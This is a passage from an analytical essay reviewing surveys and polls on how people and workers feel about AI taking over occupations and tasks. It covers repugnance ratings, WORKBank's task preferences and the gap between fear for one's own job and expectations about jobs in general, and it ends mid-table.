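Repugnance scores and fear ratings show where people object but give few clues as to why. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each respondent saw 12 of them, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Four of the uses roughly correspond to the occupations at the top of Friis and Riley's list:

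| Occupation | Closest use of AI | Acceptability | Called it risky | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 73% |
| Childcare workers | An AI robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 78% |
| Therapists | An AI psychologist as one's main mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 42% |
| Judges | AI judges in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% |

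Clergy and childcare workers have nearly the same repugnance score, but people seem to object to replacing them for different reasons. Most respondents thought a robot nanny was dangerous as well as unnatural. If robots looked after children safely for ten years, much of the concern about danger should disappear. Few respondents saw any danger in AI spiritual guidance, so better performance should do little to reduce that objection. The objection to replacing therapists seems to be more about risk than unnaturalness. Some of the 12% of occupations that Friis and Riley count as off limits may therefore be less permanently off limits than others, despite the wording of their scale.

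The comparison is loose because a use of AI is not an occupation. Asking a chatbot for spiritual guidance does not put a priest out of work, and the childcare item specified a robot that changes nappies. Small changes to a use can also change its rating considerably. For example, relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis scored 4.25, which is on the acceptable side of neutral and more than a point above the AI psychologist.

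One of the 100 uses, replacing a human worker because an AI does the job more efficiently, scored 3.68, slightly below neutral. This seems to conflict with Friis and Riley's finding that majorities would automate most occupations once AI was better and cheaper. The most likely reason is the wording, since Friis and Riley asked about the core tasks of an occupation, while Eriksson and colleagues mentioned a person being replaced. Respondents who care little whether humans do file clerks' work may still object to firing a clerk.

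The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses, and risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. These figures overstate how well the theory works. The uses ranged from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and differences that large are easier to predict than the difference between two ordinary jobs. The same people also ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "unnatural" to express it. As a stricter check, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with the ticks of those who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then still predicted a substantial 46.6% of the variation.

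Their formula for uses by organisations can be applied to particular cases. With each quality measured as the share of people who ticked it,

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability.

The formula gives 3.69 for a robot that lectures in a classroom instead of a teacher, close to the actual rating of 3.72. For replacing a worker with more efficient AI, it gives 4.05, well above the actual 3.68. This difference might arise because none of the five qualities covers harm to the person who loses the job. It might also be chance, since the formula is off by even more for AI that decides who is eligible for government benefits.

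People's explanations suggest similar concerns. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people whether anyone should develop AI to work as a lawyer, primary school teacher, IT support specialist, government eligibility interviewer or telemarketer. Another 97 judged five personal uses, such as a nutrition planner. Respondents wrote down their reasons and what would change their minds. The AI workers drew less acceptance and more disagreement than the personal uses. Acceptance of the AI workers was also lower for jobs that require more education, which is consistent with the pay pattern in Friis and Riley's survey. With only five jobs, though, a single unusual one could produce the trend. The comparison with personal uses is also weak, because those uses all concerned health and none would replace a named profession.

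Mun and colleagues sorted people's reasons into weighing costs against benefits ("it would save time") and applying a rule (some work needs a human). People who rejected a use of AI were more likely to cite a rule, often that the work called for empathy or human contact. Citing a rule may indicate an objection on principle, but it can also be a way to justify an existing dislike. A demand for empathy can also be a doubt about performance, as with De Freitas and colleagues' robot. The question about what would change people's minds is a better guide, because someone who truly objects on principle should have no answer to it.

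People are still reluctant to automate therapy, although AI has improved a good deal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), a study of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, found that people wanted less automation in mental health and emotional support than in medicine, creative work or support at work. Yet about 10% of answers on mental health chose complete automation, much the same as for medicine (10.4%) and support at work (11.1%). The low average for mental health must come mostly from people who wanted little or no automation, while a small minority would automate almost anything. Across all areas, people trusted teams of humans and AI as much as humans alone, and trusted AI alone less.

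### Why the Swiss became less accepting

Friis and Riley asked people to imagine better AI, while *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared opinion before and after AI improved. The researchers surveyed representative samples of adults in Switzerland, with 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

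Respondents judged seven decisions that an AI system might make: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a course of therapy and releasing a prisoner. These are tasks, but several are central to an occupation. The answers, averaged over the seven, were:

| How acceptable if AI made the decision | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
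|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |

The share of people who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose sharply, from 18.0% to 25.5%, but opinion as a whole shifted modestly, with the average answer on a scale of 1 to 5 falling from 2.77 to 2.60. Two-thirds still favoured some combination of human and AI in 2023, a smaller share than in the American survey. That may be because the Swiss could choose a human alone, and because most of the decisions were serious.

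The Swiss liked AI less even as it improved, which appears to contradict Friis and Riley. The reason may be that Friis and Riley told their respondents the AI was better, while the Swiss had to judge its quality for themselves, and their opinion may have lagged behind its performance.

Many Swiss respondents may well have thought AI had got worse. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that stories about bias and chatbots inventing facts made people more sceptical. Better chatbots also gave people no reason to expect AI to do better at these seven tasks, since other kinds of software handled decisions such as those about parole or insurance.

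Personal experience of those mistakes is a less likely cause. About 45% of the 2023 sample had tried ChatGPT. University graduates were probably more likely to have tried it, but their views hardly changed, while less educated people became more critical. Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), although people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

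The Swiss respondents may also have had a different kind of AI in mind. Both surveys asked respondents to think of AI systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence" such as Skynet in Terminator. In 2022, that might have suggested a formula for scoring loan applications, but by the summer of 2023 many people would have pictured a chatbot deciding who gets the loan. If so, acceptance could have fallen without anyone changing their mind about the formula.

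People may find more capable AI more threatening, an explanation that would really conflict with Friis and Riley. It is easy to approve of AI judges when nobody expects to meet one. Once a machine can hold a conversation, that meeting seems more realistic, and people may start to care about questions that used to seem theoretical, such as who is to blame for a wrong decision. In Dong and colleagues' survey, people who rated AI's potential highly were slightly more afraid of it, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, further progress could lower acceptance again.

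The Swiss data don't show which of these explanations is right. They don't even show that ChatGPT caused the change, because they come from two surveys 17 months apart with no comparison group. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions and men's only for loans, although both had lived through the same progress in AI. Bad publicity and a changed idea of what AI is seem the most plausible causes, because they can explain why acceptance fell for decisions that chatbots were not making.

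Public worry about AI was widespread in 2026, after much larger advances in the technology. GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. But people can worry about AI in general and still welcome its use for particular tasks, such as filing. Repeating Friis and Riley's question about current AI would be a better test. AI has improved a great deal since they asked it, so if people object because of AI's performance, and if they have noticed the improvement, support should already have begun to rise from 30% of occupations towards 58%.

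## Which of their own tasks workers would hand over

Hardly anyone in Friis and Riley's survey rated their own occupation, but other researchers have asked workers to rate individual tasks in their own jobs. The broadest such study is WORKBank, a database of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues at Stanford University built it between January and May 2025 from the answers of 1,500 American workers.

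### How WORKBank measures the wish to automate

Shao and colleagues took tasks from O\*NET that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, so the results give little evidence about physical work. Each worker first described their job aloud, then saw tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done. For each remaining task, they rated how worried they would be about their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. They then rated how much they would want such an AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

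A task's automation desire is the average of these last ratings. For 46.1% of tasks, it was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. It was 4 or more for 7% of tasks and 2 or less for 6%. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director would accept help with the tedious parts of the workflow but wanted "no content creation".

These tasks come from the top and bottom twenty:

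| Workers want to hand over | Score | Workers want to keep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 | Logistics analysts: asking vendors what is available | 1.50 |
| Payroll clerks: recording adjustments to pay | 4.60 | Editors: writing text | 1.60 |
| Data entry keyers: storing completed documents | 4.33 | Ticket agents: contacting customers about changes or to confirm reservations | 1.67 |
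| Logistics analysts: applying analytic methods to logistics | 4.33 | Graphic designers: creating designs and layouts | 1.78 |

Record-keeping is common among the tasks workers most want to hand over to AI, and editing and design among those they least want to. Some of the scores are odd. Logistics analysts would hand over the analysis, which sounds central to their job, but keep the calls to vendors. Tax preparers would let AI arrange appointments, but ticket agents don't want it to confirm reservations. Perhaps customer contact distracts tax preparers from their work but is the main purpose of a ticket agent's job.

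Chance could also explain the oddities. The survey collected 7,016 ratings, or at most about eight per task on average. Shao and colleagues estimate that differences between tasks explain only 5% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. With eight raters per task, their figures imply that real differences between tasks would account for only about 30% of the variation in tasks' average ratings (0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254/8)), and the rest would depend on who happened to rate each task. A single task's score is therefore weak evidence, but a pattern across many tasks, such as the low scores in the arts, is much more reliable.

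Shao and colleagues also analysed 238 tasks whose raters agreed with each other and whose average scores were far from the overall mean. Among these, the task explained 40.5% of the variation, but selecting tasks this way would raise the figure even if the scores were mostly random.

### Where wishes and abilities clash

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and engineers rate how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task. At least two of these experts rated every task, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Combining their ratings with the workers' gives four zones:

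| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Did experts think AI could? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

The two zones that workers want automated hold 56% of tasks rather than 46%, perhaps because they include tasks that average exactly 3.

The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists tax preparers among the occupations with green light tasks, which presumably include scheduling appointments. Stanford HAI's own summary, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists monitoring budgets and creating production schedules as tasks that workers wanted to hand over before AI could do them. Writing is probably the clearest clash between what AI can do and what workers want to hand over, since chatbots already wrote fluently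 in 2025 and editors scored it at 1.60.

Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the American investor Y Combinator to WORKBank's tasks to see where investors' money was going. About 41% of the matches fell in the red light and low priority zones, a result they call a critical mismatch. But those zones hold 44% of all the tasks, so the start-ups seem to choose tasks without regard to whether workers want them automated.

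The experts' ratings have quickly become outdated. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned duties that WORKBank's workers wanted to delegate into 130 tests for AI agents. In one, the agent has to check a reporter's facts against several years of water-quality data. On the harder half of the tests, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 just as the WORKBank survey ended, scored 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% a year later, and stronger models have come out since. The grading is strict, because an answer earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step is right. AI could therefore be useful for this work with a score well below 100%, but "green light" still seems to overstate what it could do in early 2025.

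Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that workers in 49% of jobs can now use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% of jobs in early 2025.

The workers' ratings may stay valid longer, because workers rated each task on the assumption that AI could do all of it. If AI came to do all 844 tasks and workers' wishes stayed the same, the R&D tasks, which workers want automated, would join the green light zone, and the low priority tasks, which they don't, would join the red light zone. The red light zone would grow from 32% of tasks to 44%.

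### Why workers keep a task

Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (rank correlation −0.28) and tasks whose loss made them fear for their job (−0.22), though both correlations are weak.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) put WORKBank's questions to 202 American workers, covering 171 tasks, and also asked how far each task felt pointless, unnecessary or done only for appearances. A rise of one standard deviation in this rating went with a rise of 0.39 points in desire for automation. Their model compares people who rated the same task, so the difference comes from how each person experiences the task, not from the task itself. This fits WORKBank's data, in which the task explains a small share of the variation in desire for automation. People can also feel differently about two parts of one job. One nurse found ordering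 and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less so.

AI may take over more than the pointless tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the same workers and tasks, and measured exposure by matching tasks to AI patents. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and in-person contact. In WORKBank, by contrast, the experts rated AI as slightly more capable at the tasks workers wanted to hand over (a correlation of 0.17). Both results could be right, because patents show what inventors are working on, while the experts were judging what AI could already do.

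WORKBank has less evidence on why workers would refuse to hand over a task. Workers who rated a task 3 or higher could pick reasons from a list, and 69% picked freeing up time for higher-value work. Those who gave a lower rating saw no such list. The evidence on workers' fears comes from a spoken question about how they imagined using AI in their daily work, which 28% answered partly or wholly negatively. Among those 28%, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or ability, 23% feared losing their job and 16% cited the lack of human qualities. Stanford HAI reports these figures as shares of everyone surveyed, but the correct shares are about 13%, 6% and 5%. Many more workers might have mentioned job loss if the question had been about it.

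Shao and colleagues also conclude that workers want more control than the technology requires. Workers placed 47.5% of tasks higher on the Human Agency Scale than the experts did, and the gap was two levels for 16.4% of tasks. Equal partnership (H3) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose H5. However, Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who thinks AI makes mistakes would choose a high level even for a task she would love to hand over. The gap may therefore reflect workers' lower opinion of AI as much as a wish for control.

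Two papers on software developers at Microsoft give better evidence about how much control developers would give AI. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 860 of them in July 2025. The developers wanted AI's help with coding, testing and chores such as documentation, but much less with mentoring. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) sorted the written answers of 448 of these developers by how much authority they would give AI. Most would let AI produce work for them to approve. Those who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf at all, while those who saw a task as part of who they are were less likely to let it make decisions. Developers were more willing to let AI decide when the task was mentally demanding.

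Fear of blame and pride in the work seem to hold people back at different points. However, the researchers inferred the level of authority from what developers wrote about where they did and didn't want AI, rather than having them choose a level themselves. They excluded 412 people who wrote too little.

Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also often wanted to keep the final say over a task while AI carried out much of it. Those who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

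### What professionals told Anthropic's interviewer

Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10–15 minutes each about how they use AI. The 1,000 people in the general sample mostly wanted to keep the tasks that define their profession and delegate routine ones to AI. A pastor, for example, hoped that AI would take over administration and "free me up to be with the people".

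In the general sample, 86% said AI saved them time, yet 55% were anxious about what it would do to their future, and 41% felt secure. A quarter of those who were anxious had set limits on their use of AI. One teacher, for example, always writes her own lesson plans. Another quarter had changed their role at work, and one interpreter was preparing to leave the profession.

Anthropic also interviewed 125 creative workers and 125 scientists, who differed on which tasks they would hand over. All the creative workers wanted to stay in control of what they made, though some admitted that they hadn't. One artist described a piece of work as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". The scientists wanted AI to propose hypotheses and design experiments, which are among the tasks most central to a scientist's identity. They held back mostly because they didn't trust the results, a concern that came up in 79% of their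 interviews. Their objection seems to be about performance, while the creative workers' is closer to a matter of principle. But the difference is partly in the wording, since the scientists were asking for a research partner and the creative workers were worried about being overruled.

Clarke and Joffe (2025) found a similar concern for control in 17 interviews with people at creative agencies, who tended to give AI a subordinate role. One interviewee, a researcher, treated ChatGPT like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst" and told it to go through customers' comments line by line.

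People may also describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly augmented their work, but 47% of tasks in Claude conversations from around that time counted as augmentation. Some of the gap may come from people revising Claude's output after the conversation ends.

These interviews are more useful for generating ideas than for estimating percentages. Anthropic recruited participants through websites that pay for small online jobs, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most workers. They also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. Anthropic's researchers included their hypotheses about each group in the interviewer's instructions, which could have steered the conversations towards the answers they expected.

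### What workers in nine countries expect from automation

Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, asked more broadly how new technology and automation affect people's work. In January 2024, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, over half of them American. Amazon sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it independently. It measures the effects workers expect rather than their approval, and covers robots as well as AI.

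The results are net scores, the percentage who saw a positive effect minus the percentage who saw a negative one:

| Effect on | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and career growth | +35 | +34 | +35 | +25 |
| Safety and comfort | +30 | +29 | +33 | +34 |
| Control over one's work | +14 | +19 | +20 | +16 |
| Pay | −1 | +3 | +10 | +7 |
| Job security | −5 | +1 | +11 | +2 |

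Workers mostly expected technology to improve the work itself but were far less sure it would help them keep their jobs or earn more. Pay and job security scored lowest in every country except Poland, where job security scored highest. Asking only whether automation is good for workers would not reveal this difference.

Workers who were satisfied with their jobs were more positive about automation, as were those who felt valued by their employer. This is compatible with WORKBank, in which people resisted handing over tasks they enjoyed, because someone can love her job, trust her employer to use technology well, and still want to keep the tasks she likes best.

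Armstrong and colleagues tested two ways of making workers more positive about new technology. Everyone read about an imaginary technology called Alpha. Some also read that they could advise on how to use it, and others that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The offer of consultation had no significant effect. The offer of a bonus made people more positive, even about their job security, but only by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Participants read just one sentence about the consultation or bonus, which is a weak substitute for getting one.

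### From losing a task to losing a job

Workers' ratings of individual tasks don't measure how they would feel about handing over the whole job. Suppose Judith, the translator from the first section, spends 24 hours a week on manuals, 12 on contracts and 4 on a novel. She gives the manuals a 5 for automation desire, the contracts a 4 and the novel a 1. Her ratings for manuals and contracts count as positive, and those two tasks fill 36 of her 40 hours. If AI took over both, she would keep the work she likes best but only a tenth of her paid hours.

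Her answers are still sensible. She might be happy to lose either the manuals or the contracts if she kept the other, yet be horrified at losing both. WORKBank's questions, including the one about job loss, each cover a single task, so they can't detect this. Workers' most common reason for wanting automation is to have more time for higher-value work. That also requires the employer to have such work and to keep paying the same person to do it.

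Researchers already use the ratings without accounting for this problem. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which proposes a way to weight the questions in AI benchmarks, uses WORKBank's scores as a stand-in for workers' welfare. It counts a task in favour of automation if the average score is 3.5 or more, so automating Judith's manuals and contracts would look like a gain for people like her. Li and colleagues describe their tests as "enhancement, not replacement" because workers want to delegate the duties involved. Yet data entry keyers want to hand over storing documents and keeping logs, and automating those duties may leave them with little work to enhance.

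Workers' expectations do seem to depend on what else they do. In the nine-country survey, office workers who often did routine tasks but seldom solved complex problems gave automation a net score of −5 for job security. Those who often did both gave it +25. Among office workers with little routine work, problem-solving made a difference of only four points. We would expect this if people welcome losing routine tasks when they have something else to offer, and fear it otherwise. Some of the +25 may come from people who give high answers to every question, but that can't explain why workers with routine jobs and few problems to solve were more pessimistic.

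Handing a task to AI can also leave the worker with a different one. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of preferences measure what workers want AI to do, not how they fare once an employer installs it and they have to work within its rules. Judith's agency might have AI translate the manuals and pay her a lower rate to correct them, though she approved only of giving up the translation and was never asked about correcting it.

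In the general sample of Anthropic's interviews, 48% of professionals had considered moving towards a role managing AI systems instead of doing the technical work themselves. But an employer may need far fewer people to oversee AI than it needed to do the work.

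## Polls that compare one's own job with jobs in general

American polls regularly find that far more people expect AI to cut jobs in general than fear for their own. These polls measure expectation and worry rather than acceptance, but the gap is relevant to acceptance because workers have little self-interested reason to oppose AI that they think threatens only other people.

### How large the gap is

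The comparison is clearest when the same people answer both questions. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) reports two surveys of American heads of household for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, conducted in December 2024 and December 2025 using a panel of about 1,300 people. In the second survey, 10% of workers rated their agreement with a statement that they were worried about losing their job to AI at 4 or 5 out of 5, about twice the share of a year earlier. But 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

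Part of this 50-point gap comes from comparing a worry with an expectation. A worker who plans to retire next year may expect layoffs in her industry, and even expect to be laid off herself, without worrying about it.

EIG also asked the same people both questions and found a much smaller gap of 18 points, with 24% calling AI a threat to their career and 42% calling it a threat to jobs. The threat option for jobs was that AI would "significantly reduce the availability or quality of jobs", while the one for careers was only that AI "could harm my career opportunities and/or job satisfaction". The career option is easier to agree with, so matching wording would probably have widened the gap. EIG asked respondents what they had earned in 2024, which suggests that the survey took place in 2025.

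Other pollsters ask the two questions in separate surveys. Gallup (2023) asks workers whether they worry about things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% said yes in August 2026, seven points more than a year before. This was the highest figure since Gallup began asking in 2017, when 13% said yes, according to Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). The result is based on only 507 workers among the 1,200 adults Gallup (2026) interviewed by telephone. Fear probably rose over the year, but the true increase could be anywhere from two to twelve points.

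Gallup's general question comes from its research with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Together, the two series give a short history of the gap:

| Year | Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | Adults who expect AI to reduce US jobs | Gap in points |
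|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% | 75% | 53 |
| 2025 | 20% | 73% | 53 |
| 2026 | 27% | 79% | 52 |

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own jobs and on jobs in general, by similar amounts, so the gap between the two has hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University polls from April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and the share concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% (GovTech, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*). The gap grew from 35 points to 40, a change small enough to be due to chance.

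Pew Research Center's newest figures cover jobs in general but not respondents' own jobs. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 71% of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more. In 2024, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs. In October of that year, 32% of workers told Pew that AI at work would lead to fewer opportunities for them in the long run. The 2024 figure for jobs in general was about double the figure for workers' own opportunities, although the general question went to all adults and the personal question only to workers.

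Pew also asked the general question in a survey of 37 countries. Pessimism about jobs was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*), and the United States was the third most pessimistic country (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*).

### How the question moves the answer

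The share of American workers who fear for their own jobs ranges from 6% to 32%, depending largely on the statement they are asked to agree with. The lowest figure comes from an Ipsos survey of 1,533 adults in the workforce, conducted on 11–16 June 2026. Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI* reports that most workers expected AI to affect their work, but only 6% thought it would replace their job. In Gallup's large panel of employees, 18% thought in early 2026 that technology was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their current job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

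| Survey | Date | What workers said about their own job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | June 2026 | AI will replace it | 6% |
| Bracha and colleagues | December 2025 | Worried about losing it to AI | 10% |
| Gallup employee panel | Early 2026 | Technology is likely to eliminate it within five years | 18% |
| EIG | Probably 2025 | AI is a threat that could harm their career | 24% |
| Saad | August 2026 | Worried that technology will make it obsolete | 27% |
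| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make it obsolete | 30% |
| Pew Research Center | October 2024 | AI will mean fewer opportunities for them | 32% |

Fewer people agree with stronger claims, both across questions and among the answers to a single question. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that in most surveys since 2023, only 3–4% of Gallup's panel thought it *very* likely that they would lose their job. The gap between what people expect for their own job and for jobs in general therefore depends on which figures are compared. It is large if this 3–4% is compared with the 79% who expect fewer jobs, and small in EIG's figures.

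One poll from June 2026 seems to contradict the others. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 70% of 2,585 registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace "their jobs". But the accompanying chart's title refers to AI "replacing workers". If respondents took the question to be about workers in general, the 70% figure is roughly in line with the other polls.

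The European evidence has a similar problem with its answer options. In spring 2025, YouGov asked more than 11,000 adults in the United Kingdom, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain what generative AI meant for their job security. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that a third saw an opportunity, a third a threat and a third both. Those shares leave no room for people who expected no effect, whereas 38% of EIG's respondents chose the neutral option for their career. The Exeter study therefore can't show that Europeans are more fearful than Americans. It also can't measure the gap between people's views of their own job and of jobs in general, because it has no question about jobs in general. It is better evidence of which groups feel threatened. In Britain, 58% of people who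 considered themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class.

Some of the organisations behind these polls have an interest in the answers. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group whose other projects include End Corporate Profiteering, commissioned the Ipsos survey. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) emphasises that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners, while Ipsos, using the same data, emphasises how low the overall figure is. Gallup sells advice on developing managers, and Makridis concludes that good managers reduce fear of AI. These interests don't make either set of percentages wrong, but they are a reason to look at the survey questions before the headlines. The Boston Fed, Pew and the universities have no comparable stake.

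### Differences between industries

In the Boston Fed's survey, workers in consumer services were the most likely to be worried about their own jobs (23%), followed by those in leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%). Only 2% of workers in educational services were worried, and 3% of those in a combined group of trade, manufacturing and transportation.

Workers in education and in trade, manufacturing and transportation were almost equally worried about their own jobs, but their expectations for their industries differed widely. In education, 30% expected layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry, 28 points more than the share worried about their own job. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65% did, a gap of 62 points. One possible reason is that an industry contains many occupations. A warehouse worker who thinks AI will replace the accounts staff expects cuts in her industry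 but has no particular reason to fear for her own job. Teachers make up much of their industry and may simply expect less change.

The industry figures are rough because a panel of 1,300 people leaves few respondents in each industry. If 100 education workers answered, 2% would be two people, and the true share could range from under 1% to about 7%. For consumer services, the range would be 16% to 32%. The difference between education and consumer services is probably real, but the difference between education and the trade group is too small to distinguish from chance.

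Workers expected new jobs as well as cuts. More than half of those in firm services and leisure services thought AI would create new positions in their industry, as did 37% in consumer services.

In Gallup's data, workers' fears seem to depend partly on what AI can do. Makridis matched the panel's answers to exposure scores and found that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear for their jobs, and that the gap began to widen in early 2026. In finance and insurance, nearly a third of workers expected to lose their job within five years, according to the management website People Managing People. Worry was also high in leisure services, which fits the pattern less well because much of that work has to be done in person. The worry there may reflect job insecurity that predates AI, or the small sample.

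Most of these differences don't show up when polls group workers into broad categories. In the Ipsos survey, white-collar workers were barely more likely than all workers to expect to be replaced (7% against 6%). In EIG's survey, people in service jobs, such as shop and hospital staff, were more likely than others to call AI a threat to jobs in general, but EIG found no statistical difference in how they saw their own careers.

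### Why the gap need not be a mistake

Workers who expect AI to cut jobs in their occupation, but don't expect to lose their own, aren't necessarily fooling themselves. Suppose 1,000 payroll clerks each have a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within five years, and all of them know it. About 200 will lose their jobs, so all 1,000 should say yes if a pollster asks whether AI will cut payroll jobs. If the pollster asks whether they expect to lose their own job, they should all say no, because each has an 80% chance of keeping it. The poll would show a gap of 100 points between the two questions.

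A poll's result depends on how likely job loss has to seem before workers say yes, which varies with the question. A worker asked "do you expect to lose your job?" should say yes only if she puts the chance at about 50% or more. Asked "are you worried about losing your job?", she might say yes at 10%, since even a small chance of losing one's income is worrying. With those thresholds, clerks who all put their chance at 20% would say no to the first question and yes to the second. Differences in wording probably explain much of the range from 6% to 32% in the polls.

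It also means the gap is a poor measure of how well people understand their situation. If the clerks' risk rose to 60% and they all knew it, everyone would say yes to both questions. The gap would close because the clerks were in more danger, even though they were no more realistic than before.

Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 5% of an industry's workers retire or leave every year and employers replace none of them, the industry has 40% fewer jobs after ten years. This hurts the people who would have been hired. A worker in such an industry would be right to expect AI to cut jobs while feeling safe in their own.

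Brown and Rothschild (2026) report in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that, in the autumn of 2026, new American claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Yet hiring was weak, and people put their chance of finding another job within three months of a layoff at just 46%. In a Pew survey that ended on 4 October, a record 48% of adults were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find a job. AI isn't necessarily the cause of the weak hiring, but the figures show that people can reasonably worry about the job market while feeling confident in their current job.

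Weak hiring would also help to explain why older people in Gallup's 2026 surveys were more pessimistic about jobs in general but less worried about their own. Among adults aged 45–59, 84% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 75% of those under 30. But only a fifth of workers aged 45 and over worried about their own job becoming obsolete, compared with more than a third of those aged 18–44. Seniority may protect older workers, and some will retire before the ten years are up. But EIG found no statistical difference by age on either question.

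Own-job questions usually leave out people who no longer have a job. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of unemployed people thought AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people. A poll of only employed people would leave out some of the workers with the most reason to worry, which can explain part of the gap between views of one's own job and views of jobs in general.

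### What would show bias

To find out whether workers are too optimistic about themselves, a survey needs two numbers from each person. One is p, the chance that they will lose their own job to AI within, say, five years. The other is q, the percentage of workers like them (in the same occupation, with similar experience and a similar employer) who they think will lose theirs in the same period. The test is whether

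average p − average q = 0.

If the survey covers a fair cross-section of the group, the two averages should match, because the average risk in a group is the share of its members who can expect to lose their jobs. Individuals' risks may well differ, but the differences should cancel out. A clearly negative result would mean that people exempt themselves from what they predict for others.

Here is the test for two invented offices of five payroll clerks, all of whom think that 20% of clerks like them will lose their jobs:

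| | Own chance of losing the job | Average p | Average q | Difference |
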